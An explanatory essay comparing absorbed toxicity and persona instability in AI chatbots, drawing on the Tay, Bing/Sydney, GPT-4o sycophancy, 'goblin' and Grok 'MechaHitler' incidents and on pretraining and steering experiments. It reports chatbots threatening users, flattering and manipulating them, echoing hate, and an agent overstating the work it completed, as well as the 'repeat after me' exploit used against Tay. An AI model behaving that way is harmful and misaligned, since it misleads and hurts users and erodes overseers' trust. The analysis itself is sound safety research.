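# Absorbed toxicity and persona instability in AI chatbots: two failures compared

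## What the two failures are and how they could be told apart

An AI chatbot is a program that converses with people using a large language model, a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. In absorbed toxicity, the chatbot produces harmful content that it picked up from its training text, a user's messages, or a document its software fetched. The usual example is Microsoft's Tay, which picked up racist language from Twitter users in 2016. In persona instability, the character the chatbot presents (its name, tone, traits and description of itself) changes when nobody meant it to. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which began calling itself Sydney in 2023, is the usual example of this. Whether these are really two failures matters to anyone testing or fixing a chatbot, because a developer who has fixed one may assume the other is fixed too.

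In an invented example of absorbed toxicity, a travel company runs a chatbot called Milo, and a user asks it whether a certain district is pleasant to stay in. Milo's software retrieves a forum page on which someone calls the people of the district vermin. The reply is as cheerful as usual and signed Milo, but it recommends another part of town because the locals are vermin. The chatbot has kept its name, tone and job, and an engineer could trace the vile content to the forum page.

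In that last requirement, "reproduces" has to mean that the particular slur, claim or instruction has a recognisable counterpart in the training text, a user message or a fetched document. Otherwise the requirement would cover everything a language model writes, since all of it comes, in a loose sense, from training text. Anyone with the logs can check user messages and fetched documents. Training text is much harder to check, so a charge of absorbed toxicity will often rest on inference.

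Now suppose that another user talks to Milo through the night about a divorce. At first Milo presents itself as travel software and offers sympathy. Sixty messages later, it claims that it was married once too, in Lisbon, and begs the user not to log off. Milo is no longer the character that the company put on its site, though its replies contain no slurs and probably nothing that a moderator would delete.

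When such a change happens during a conversation and leads away from the intended persona, gradually or early on, it is persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines the term as progressive divergence from an assigned role, while *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines it as a gradual move away from the personality that the provider specified. If a model playing a rude customer in a staff training exercise turns polite after ten messages, it has drifted under the first definition but not the second, because it has moved away from its role and towards its provider's personality. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe drift as a slide into "harmful or bizarre" behaviour that is untypical of the model. Including harm in the definition partly settles whether drift is harmful, which experiments should determine,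 so a definition that leaves harm out is better suited to a comparison with toxicity.

### Where a failure can sit: weights and context

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a forum thread well, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their aims, manners and tempers. The corpus will include trolls as well as patient teachers, and a pretrained model can continue text in either voice.

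Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting it until the Assistant's answers are closer to what they want. According to Lu and colleagues, the usual methods are training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of conduct. This produces the default assistant persona, the helpful character that appears when nobody has assigned another. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, the toxic sentence and the stray character both come from the same corpus, which is a fair reason to suspect that the two failures are the same.

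Both stages of training set the model's weights, billions of numbers that ordinarily stay fixed while the chatbot is in use. The context is all the text the model reads before it replies, including the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which users usually do not see), the earlier turns and any retrieved documents. Milo's vermin came from the context, while a slur left over from pretraining would come from the weights.

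Context alone can change a model's behavior substantially, without any change to its weights. Marks and colleagues note that in 2021 Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant out of a model that had only been pretrained, by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical account of how this is possible. They show that a block of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, produces the same result with the context as it would without the context but with slightly altered weights in one layer.

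Weights and context differ in how many users they can affect and how easily a problem can be removed, not in strength. Text in the context affects the model only while it remains there, and an operator can delete the offending passage. What is in the weights can surface with any user. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, explains that it is hard to remove because the relevant knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, with no module to inspect or swap. Content can also move from the context into the weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats the two as channels for the same information, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) as the step that writes it into the weights.

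Knowing whether a failure came from the weights or the context is useful, but it does not by itself show whether the failure is toxicity or instability. Toxic content can enter through the weights, because of bad training data, or through the context. A persona can also come from either source, since post-training sets one in the weights and a system prompt can set another in the context. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) further distinguishes, within the context, between a persona that system-level instructions hold in place and one that merely remains visible in the conversation.

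### Looking inside the model and grading what comes out

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept or trait. Lu and colleagues computed the direction of being the Assistant as the difference between models' average activations when answering as themselves and when playing characters from a list of 275. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for toxicity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate toxic from harmless texts by the activations they cause.

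Steering changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a direction while it runs. In the simplest form, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. If the behaviour changes as expected, the direction plays a causal part in it, which a successful probe alone cannot establish. However, a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so directions overlap, and Li and colleagues note that a push along one direction also pushes along the others it overlaps with. Steering to reduce toxicity might therefore disturb the persona simply because their directions overlap.

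A feature is an interpretable direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers don't have to choose the concept beforehand. Marks and colleagues cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active on text where humans show those traits, and that bring out the same behaviour in the Assistant when researchers inject them.

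The other two instruments analyze only text. A toxicity classifier scores a passage for toxicity. The standard one since 2017 has been Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that it scores short texts without considering the speaker or the conversation, and systematically misses hate that relies on background knowledge. Its scores have also changed over time. When a group rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active only until December 31, 2026, after which nobody can rerun the studies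 that rely on it. Milo's marriage in Lisbon would presumably be scored as non-toxic, since every sentence in it is polite.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's responses against written instructions. It can grade almost anything that one can describe. Lu and colleagues used judges to decide whether a reply was harmful and, with different instructions, whether the model still spoke as an AI or had become somebody else. Their harm judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers, which sounds better than it may be. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges through about 541,000 judgments and compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa,

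$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. On MT-Bench, a common test set of paired answers, 85% raw agreement with humans went with a kappa of about 0.48. Two of the judges repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly and still leaned heavily towards an answer because of its place in the pair.

A judge's reliability also depends on what it has to look for. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found six judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The study did not grade personas, but a slip of character seems closer to the subtle cases than to the blatant ones, so being good at spotting slurs is not enough reason to trust a judge on whether Milo is still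 in character.

### The test of distinctness

With these instruments, "distinct" can have a meaning that one can check. Absorbed toxicity and persona instability are distinct kinds of failure if

1. each can occur without the other,
2. a detector for one misses the other, and
3. a repair for one leaves the other in place.

Separate occurrence is the easiest to establish because it takes only one clear case of each failure without the other. But it is weak evidence about causes, because a fever and a rash can each appear alone during the same disease. Evidence from detection depends on the quality of the detector. Perspective would miss Milo's marriage, but it also misses a good deal of hate, so a miss helps tell the failures apart only if the detector reliably catches what it was built to find.

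Testing repairs gives the most direct evidence about the cause, but the results are easy to misread. A filter that blocks every third reply would reduce both failures without affecting the cause of either. Repairs are more informative when they act on a particular mechanism, for instance by removing a toxic document from the context or by keeping the model in its usual character. If such a repair stops the failure it targets but the other persists, that mechanism was not the whole cause of both. If both stop, a common cause becomes more likely, unless the repair simply made the model say less.

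Some of the three conditions can hold while others fail. Even if the two failures occur separately and the detector for each misses the other, the same fix might work for both, in which case a developer would need two detectors but only one fix.

The test is needed even though a slur and an imaginary marriage are so unlike, because symptoms alone do not establish causes. In *M-CARE*, a scheme for writing up AI misbehaviour in the style of medical case reports, Jeong (2026) argues against sorting by symptom. Two models may both state falsehoods, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its system prompt demands an answer however unsure the model is. These failures need different fixes. Different symptoms may also share a cause. An autonomous agent called Hazel_OC asked no clarifying question about any of 76 ambiguous instructions, and in another case it promised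 to carry out 94% of tasks and carried out 31%. Jeong traces both habits to training that rewards the appearance of competence and agreeableness. The agent reported these figures itself, which is the lowest grade of evidence in Jeong's scheme, so the diagnosis is a hypothesis. It is coherent, which is enough to show that different symptoms do not prove different causes.

Hazel_OC also illustrates why one test would not be enough even if the two failures shared a cause, since tests detect symptoms rather than causes. Counting clarifying questions doesn't reveal broken promises, even if both come from the same training. Likewise, even if a single defect caused everything that went wrong with Milo, a tester using only a toxicity classifier would still pass the version that claims to have been married.

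*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) lists 32 AI dysfunctions and separates the two failures by cause. One is learned emulation of harmful human behaviour, with Tay as the example, and the other is the sudden appearance of a contrary "evil twin" persona. In a pilot study, 12 people chose among three diagnoses for each of 20 incidents and matched the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. This is evidence that people can apply the labels, but not that the causes differ. The paper attributes emulation to pathological human text in the training data, and the persona to adversarial role play and "evil twin" tropes. These causes are similar, because a model also learns tropes from text. Watson and Hessami expect their categories to overlap.

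What one can establish without any experiment is that the two failures are separable in principle. Milo can supply an example for each combination:

| | No toxic content | Toxic content |
|---|---|---|
| **Persona intact** | Milo recommends a quiet hotel in its usual voice. | Milo, cheerful as ever, repeats the forum's line about vermin. |
| **Persona not intact** | Milo claims a marriage in Lisbon and begs the user to stay. | Milo claims to be an embittered local landlord and calls the neighbours vermin. |

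None of the four is contradictory, so all are conceivable. How often each occurs in real systems is a matter for evidence.

The table depends on how one scores a persona. Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. If harmlessness is one of the traits that make up the persona, toxic content with an intact persona is impossible by definition. To keep that combination possible, a grader has to set the offensive content aside and judge the name, the tone, the account of itself and the remaining traits. The landlord example needs similar caution. "Vermin" may come from the forum page, in which case the toxicity is absorbed, but a character that has gone astray can also produce a threat with no recognisable source. A classifier would score both replies as toxic, but only the one with a source is absorbed toxicity.

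## What happened with Tay, Bing, ChatGPT and Grok

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have each had a chatbot fail in public and published an explanation. These incidents are better evidence than anything that happens to Milo, but the explanations vary widely in detail, and outsiders could check only parts of them.

### Tay: dictated tweets and its own replies

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay had the manner of a good-natured young woman. Within a day it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft suspended the account. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by then, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

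Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets by writing "repeat after me", and Tay would post whatever came next. But Wikipedia also records replies that nobody dictated. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for example, Tay answered that it was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* likewise reports that the account first parroted users and ultimately generated racially charged conversations of its own.

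The dictated tweets are a very clear case of absorbed toxicity, because their source is the user's own message. The source of the Holocaust reply is unknown. It could have come from the public data Microsoft trained Tay on, or from other users. At the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Tailoring would keep one user's slurs largely within that user's conversations, much as context does in a current chatbot, whereas learning from everybody would spread them to other users' conversations, as a change to the weights does. The popular story that Twitter taught Tay to be racist assumes that Tay learned from everybody, but Microsoft never described such learning in any detail.

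Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave the company's account in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), two days after the launch. Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited "a vulnerability", and admitted a critical oversight, but did not identify the vulnerability. It is not publicly known whether "repeat after me" was a built-in function or something Tay had learned. Lee said the developers had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay beforehand, so Tay failed despite precautions against abuse.

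Microsoft took Tay offline and promised to bring it back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describe a short return in which Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. They also describe a successor, Zo, which one headline called a censored version of Tay. People outside Microsoft could read the tweets and see what had provoked many of them, but they could not check why Tay had answered as it did.

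### Bing and the long conversation

Microsoft opened its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, to a limited group of users in early February 2023. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, soon got it to reveal an alter ego called Sydney, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023). He published the chatbot's rules on Twitter. In a later exchange, recorded in the AI Incident Database, Bing told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him and called him a potential threat. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, had a long conversation in which the chatbot declared its love and urged him to leave his wife. GeekWire reports that the conversation unsettled Roose so much that he could not sleep.

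The name Sydney is weaker evidence of persona instability than it seems, because it was Microsoft's internal alias for the chatbot and appeared in the system prompt. A model that called itself Sydney was revealing part of its instructions rather than inventing a character. The threats and declarations of love are better evidence, since no company would want a search engine to produce them.

On February 15 Microsoft offered an explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes reflects the tone of the person asking. It added that reaching this state took a lot of prompting,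 so most people would never see it.

Confusion depends on how much text has accumulated in the context, whereas mirroring depends on what the user has written and could in principle begin with the first hostile message. Microsoft's main repair, announced days later in another post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, limited users to five turns per session (a turn being one question and one reply) and 50 per day. After five turns, users had to start a new topic with an empty context. The company justified the cap by saying that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap left less time both for confusion to develop and for a hostile user to set the tone, so even complete success would not have shown which mechanism was responsible. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and added a switch that let users choose between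 precise, balanced and creative replies.

There is some reason to doubt that conversation length fully explains Sydney's hostility. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Sydney had rattled users months before the new Bing came out. If the hostile character was already appearing then, it was not first discovered during Microsoft's first week of wider testing. However, the early users may also have had long conversations, so their complaints do not refute Microsoft's explanation. Outsiders had screenshots and transcripts, but they had no access to the model with its full context and could not vary the length while holding the tone fixed.

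### ChatGPT's flattery, and some goblins

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

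OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for example on whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Users tend to rate agreeable answers well, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

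An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = a\,r_{\text{main}} + b\,r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ set how much each signal counts. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the frank reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64, although the main signal still prefers frankness. Repeated over a great many answers, training of this sort would make the model more flattering with everyone. OpenAI published no formula or figures, and it described its diagnosis as an early assessment. New ways of using memory and fresher data may also have contributed, and the company had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse.

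Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Their approval is unsurprising if the fault was a tendency to please users. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began returning all users to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore used the context to counter a fault in the weights before replacing the weights. It also promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let personality problems block a launch.

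OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison had called that post "relatively thin", but he compared OpenAI's longer follow-up to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). The follow-up is the most detailed account of a cause in any of the four incidents. Outsiders still had to take it on trust, because testing it would mean repeating the training without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

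OpenAI published better evidence about a later, stranger incident. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI audited its training data and found that, in 76.2% of datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

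OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's answers mentioning creatures had then gone into the data for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and also tended to mention goblins, so the company added an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

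The goblin incident hurt nobody, but it shows a trait spreading from an optional persona into the default one through training. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction about goblins, so any user can compare the model's behaviour with and without it. This comparison tests the repair rather than the original cause, but no other company in these incidents gave outsiders as much opportunity to experiment.

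### Grok's 16 hours

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. USA Today's *'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that on July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, used antisemitic phrases and attacked users with traditionally Jewish surnames. It also called itself MechaHitler, which Maginative notes is the name of a version of Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. xAI disabled the chatbot that evening.

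xAI gave its explanation at the end of the week, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company had updated code that feeds into Grok on X. The update brought back deprecated instructions, which xAI no longer meant to use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers looked for the cause by running ablations, which involve removing parts of a system and observing what changes. They singled out three instructions: to "tell it like it is" and not fear offending the politically correct; to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply; and to answer "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

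According to xAI, the instruction about tone made Grok prioritize the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing. xAI said this led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances to make its replies engaging. The company said it had removed the deprecated code and restructured the system. It also published the new system prompt and announced content filters, and X deleted some of the posts.

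Musk had given a simpler explanation, quoted by PC Gamer, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified" in a post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. According to KnowTechie's summary, Johnston argued that Grok had sometimes started the hateful content without provocation. Engadget also reported Nazi references that nobody had prompted.

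The objection is stronger against Musk than against xAI. If nobody in a thread had written anything hateful, Grok cannot have been manipulated by that thread or have copied its tone. But xAI also blamed the instructions to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence, which might bring out hateful content in an innocent conversation. That could happen only if the model had already learned such content, and xAI's account is least detailed on this point. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that the company blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, while publishing little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. The ablations cannot settle whether the underlying model was also at fault, because they compare different instructions on the same model, and another model following the same three passages might only have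 been rude.

At about the same time, over the July 4 weekend, xAI also updated Grok's public prompt to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Czopek concludes that both Grok's training and the material it gathers probably played a part. Outsiders could read the public prompt, but they learned of the deprecated passages only when xAI chose to quote them, and they could not rerun the ablations. xAI had already blamed a prompt in May 2025, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and kept raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. The company cited an "unauthorized modification", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

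xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, in the same week, and users who asked its most expensive version for its surname got the answer "Hitler". TechIssuesToday (2025) quotes a user who said people had repeatedly reproduced the result, and reports speculation that online talk about MechaHitler was responsible. xAI confirmed something similar on July 15, in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said Grok 4 had no surname, so the model searched the internet for one and found a viral meme about the earlier incident.

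xAI's statement covered another habit as well. Asked for its opinion, Grok 4 would look up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and align its answer with that. The company changed the prompt again. The new wording, as The Decoder (2025) reports, required answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. Outsiders were in a better position here than in July's first incident, since anyone with a subscription could ask for the surname, and Grok 4's visible reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts.

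### How incident databases classify the cases

Catalogues of AI incidents sort mainly by harm, so they are a poor guide to the difference between absorbed toxicity and persona instability. The AI Incident Database files both Tay and Grok's posts of July 8 under "exposure to toxic content", a category in a scheme from MIT. A computer program assigned both labels. The label fairly describes what readers saw, but Microsoft blamed hostile users for Tay's posts, while xAI blamed its own code for Grok's.

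Tay's entry contains some fields about causes. Under the MIT scheme, it lists the main cause as human, the harm as intentional and the timing as after deployment, which follows Microsoft's account of an attack. Another scheme in the entry divides failures into problems of specification (the designers asked for the wrong thing), robustness (the system handled its inputs badly) and assurance (nobody could adequately monitor or control it). The entry lists all three for Tay, which is defensible but doesn't help anyone decide what to repair.

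The AI Incident Database records Bing's trouble in two entries. *Incident 503* covers threats against users, "sometimes as an unintended persona". *Incident 477* covers the long conversations as a case of hallucination, the usual word for a model confidently making things up. Microsoft's explanation about long sessions and its cap on turns are in *Incident 477*, although one would most want them to explain the threats. Anyone counting incidents of persona instability by searching for a category of that name would find neither entry.

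The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that classifies cases differently. It lists *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* (2025) as an incident rather than a hazard because harm was already occurring, regardless of whether that harm came from training, a prompt or a web search. A count from either catalogue can therefore show how often the press reports toxic output, but not how often a persona broke down beforehand.

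### The cases and the three-part test

The cases can be sorted by whether anyone can identify a source for the troublesome text and whether the chatbot's self-presentation changed.

| Case | Identifiable source | Change in self-presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, dictated tweets | The user's tweet | None apparent |
| Tay, its own replies | Only by inference | None apparent |
| Bing as Sydney | For the name, but not for the threats | Within conversations |
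| GPT-4o's flattery | None needed | Between versions |
| The goblins | Training data, but harmless | Between versions |
| Grok on July 8 | The thread, for some posts | Yes, including its name |
| Grok 4's surname | A meme found by web search | Yes, its account of itself |

These cases support the first condition of the test, that each failure can occur without the other. Tay repeated slurs on command while apparently keeping its name and teenage manner. GPT-4o changed character without anyone feeding it slurs, and it did not drift, because the flattery was there from the first message of a conversation. Bing is harder to classify. Its threats were harmful, and Microsoft thought the model had partly mirrored its users, but borrowing someone's hostile tone is not the same as reproducing a particular threat. The threats belong with persona instability unless they had a recognisable source in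 the training text, which no outsider could check.

The incidents offer less evidence about detection. OpenAI's safety tests focused on direct harms by malicious users, and the flattering model got through the whole review, including evaluations meant to cover personality. This supports the idea that a test for one kind of harm can miss a change of character, though the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the scores. Microsoft's filters also missed much of what Tay posted, even though they were meant to catch toxicity.

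The repairs were too broad to show much about causes. Bing's cap on conversation length would not have stopped a user from dictating a slur to Tay in a single tweet, which suggests that the two chatbots needed different repairs, though nobody tested this. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, which reversed every change in the update at once. For Grok, xAI disabled the chatbot, removed the old instructions and restructured the system, while X deleted posts, so it is impossible to tell which of these measures, if any single one, ended the hateful posts and the MechaHitler persona.

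If xAI is nevertheless right about the three passages, Grok's behaviour on July 8 is evidence against a clean separation between the two failures. The same instructions made the model repeat hate from the thread, which is absorbed toxicity, and present itself as somebody else. The new character was itself partly borrowed, since its name came from a game. When the model copied the thread's tone, it was following its system prompt and to that extent playing its assigned role, although xAI had meant to withdraw that role. This was therefore not drift in the ordinary sense. Yet none of the passages xAI quoted told the model to call itself MechaHitler, and the unprovoked posts had no source in the thread. Neither term describes the whole episode, because absorbed toxicity does not cover the change of name and persona instability does not cover the copying.

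The two failures overlap completely in the case of Grok 4's surname, because the text the model absorbed was a description of itself. Removing the meme from the search results would have removed both the offensive name and the false self-description from that reply. Detecting the two failures still requires different checks. A toxicity classifier might flag "Hitler", but if the meme had named Grok "Smith", only a check on the persona would have found anything wrong.

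## How toxic content passes from data and users into a model's outputs

Toxic text can reach a chatbot's replies from its pretraining data, from user text that a developer later trained it on, or from the current context. The tweets that users dictated to Tay came from the context, as did the meme from which Grok 4 took its surname.

### Toxic text in the pretraining corpus

A model pretrained on many abusive forum threads is more likely to produce abuse when it continues text that resembles the start of such a thread. It can do this without having memorised any of the threads.

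Developers try to remove some of this text before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters for personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers rely on simple rules, such as filtering by web address or profanity, that remove a small amount of harmful content. Some toxic text therefore remains, though it is hard to say how much. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that a safety classifier rated 4.7% of the distinct documents in a large sample of Dolma 3, an open corpus, as harmful, but a second check lowered most of the ratings it covered.

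Post-training may hide what a model learned in pretraining without removing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and then trained them to refuse harmful requests, which they seldom fulfilled afterwards. But when the team fine-tuned the standard model on school maths problems, its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, rose almost fourfold, to 38.8%. The maths problems contained nothing harmful, so the tendency to comply must have survived the safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that post-training removed most of the effect of pretraining text on tests of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The two results are compatible, because a test given straight after post-training cannot show what further training might bring back.

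### The 4chan experiment

Li and colleagues deliberately added toxic text to a pretraining corpus rather than keeping it out. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, mixed with posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. The proportion of 4chan posts ranged from 0 to 25%, in steps of five points. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so adding 4chan posts did not reduce the amount of clean text. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the team trained each version twice with different random seeds.

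Their reason for expecting any benefit was geometric. They measured how badly the direction of a feature $i$ overlaps with the others by its entanglement,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a line with at least one of them. In a toy transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and adding examples of them brought their entanglement down sharply. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction it also uses for other things, and steering it away from toxicity would damage those too.

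To check this in Olmo-1B, the team used ToxiGen, a set of toxic and benign statements about 13 demographic groups. They fed the model 8,960 of these statements and trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text. On average, probes on the model trained on 25% 4chan data were only about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model. The 4chan model also had more heads on which the probe did very well, which matters more for steering because the team steered just 30 heads.

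For the main test, the team gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic completions. They then used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 100. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

| Pretraining corpus | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
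|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan data made the model more toxic without steering, but less toxic than the clean model with steering of any strength. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data. At higher shares it rose again, but stayed below the clean model's.

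The lowest toxicity scores came with a higher loss of 3.23, which means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, compared with 13 for the clean model without steering. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Its advantage on ToxiGen may be partly due to the probes, which the team had trained on ToxiGen statements.

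Other repairs gave mixed support. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score to 13.02 for the model trained with 10% 4chan data, but only to 29.67 for the model trained on clean data. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers left a much smaller gap, 25.78 against 28.00. The team also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using an algorithm that searches for text that makes a model comply. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance.

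The experiment shows that 4chan text in the corpus raised toxicity overall, but not that any particular completion copied a 4chan post, because nobody checked the completions against the posts. The models were also very weak, answering between 31% and 33% of questions correctly on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing would get 25%. A commercial model is trained on vastly more text, and even a well-filtered corpus of that size may contain enough abuse for the model to represent toxicity clearly. In that case, adding more would only make the model more toxic. Li and colleagues tell developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment, and 10% should not be treated as a general recommendation.

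### The dispute over filtering

The obvious argument for filtering is that models reproduce what they are trained on. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found this in image generators. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe, and that share rose steadily with further contamination. The effect depended on the proportion of unsafe images rather than their number. This agrees with what Li and colleagues saw in their own models before steering, so the dispute is about what happens once a developer has also applied post-training or steering.

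Maini and colleagues used a classifier to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5, and trained one model only on text that scored 0. After fine-tuning on maths, this model had an attack success rate of 43.8%, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on all the text. They suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. However, they also note that the safe subset covers fewer facts, so a lack of exposure to harm may not be the only reason for the higher rate.

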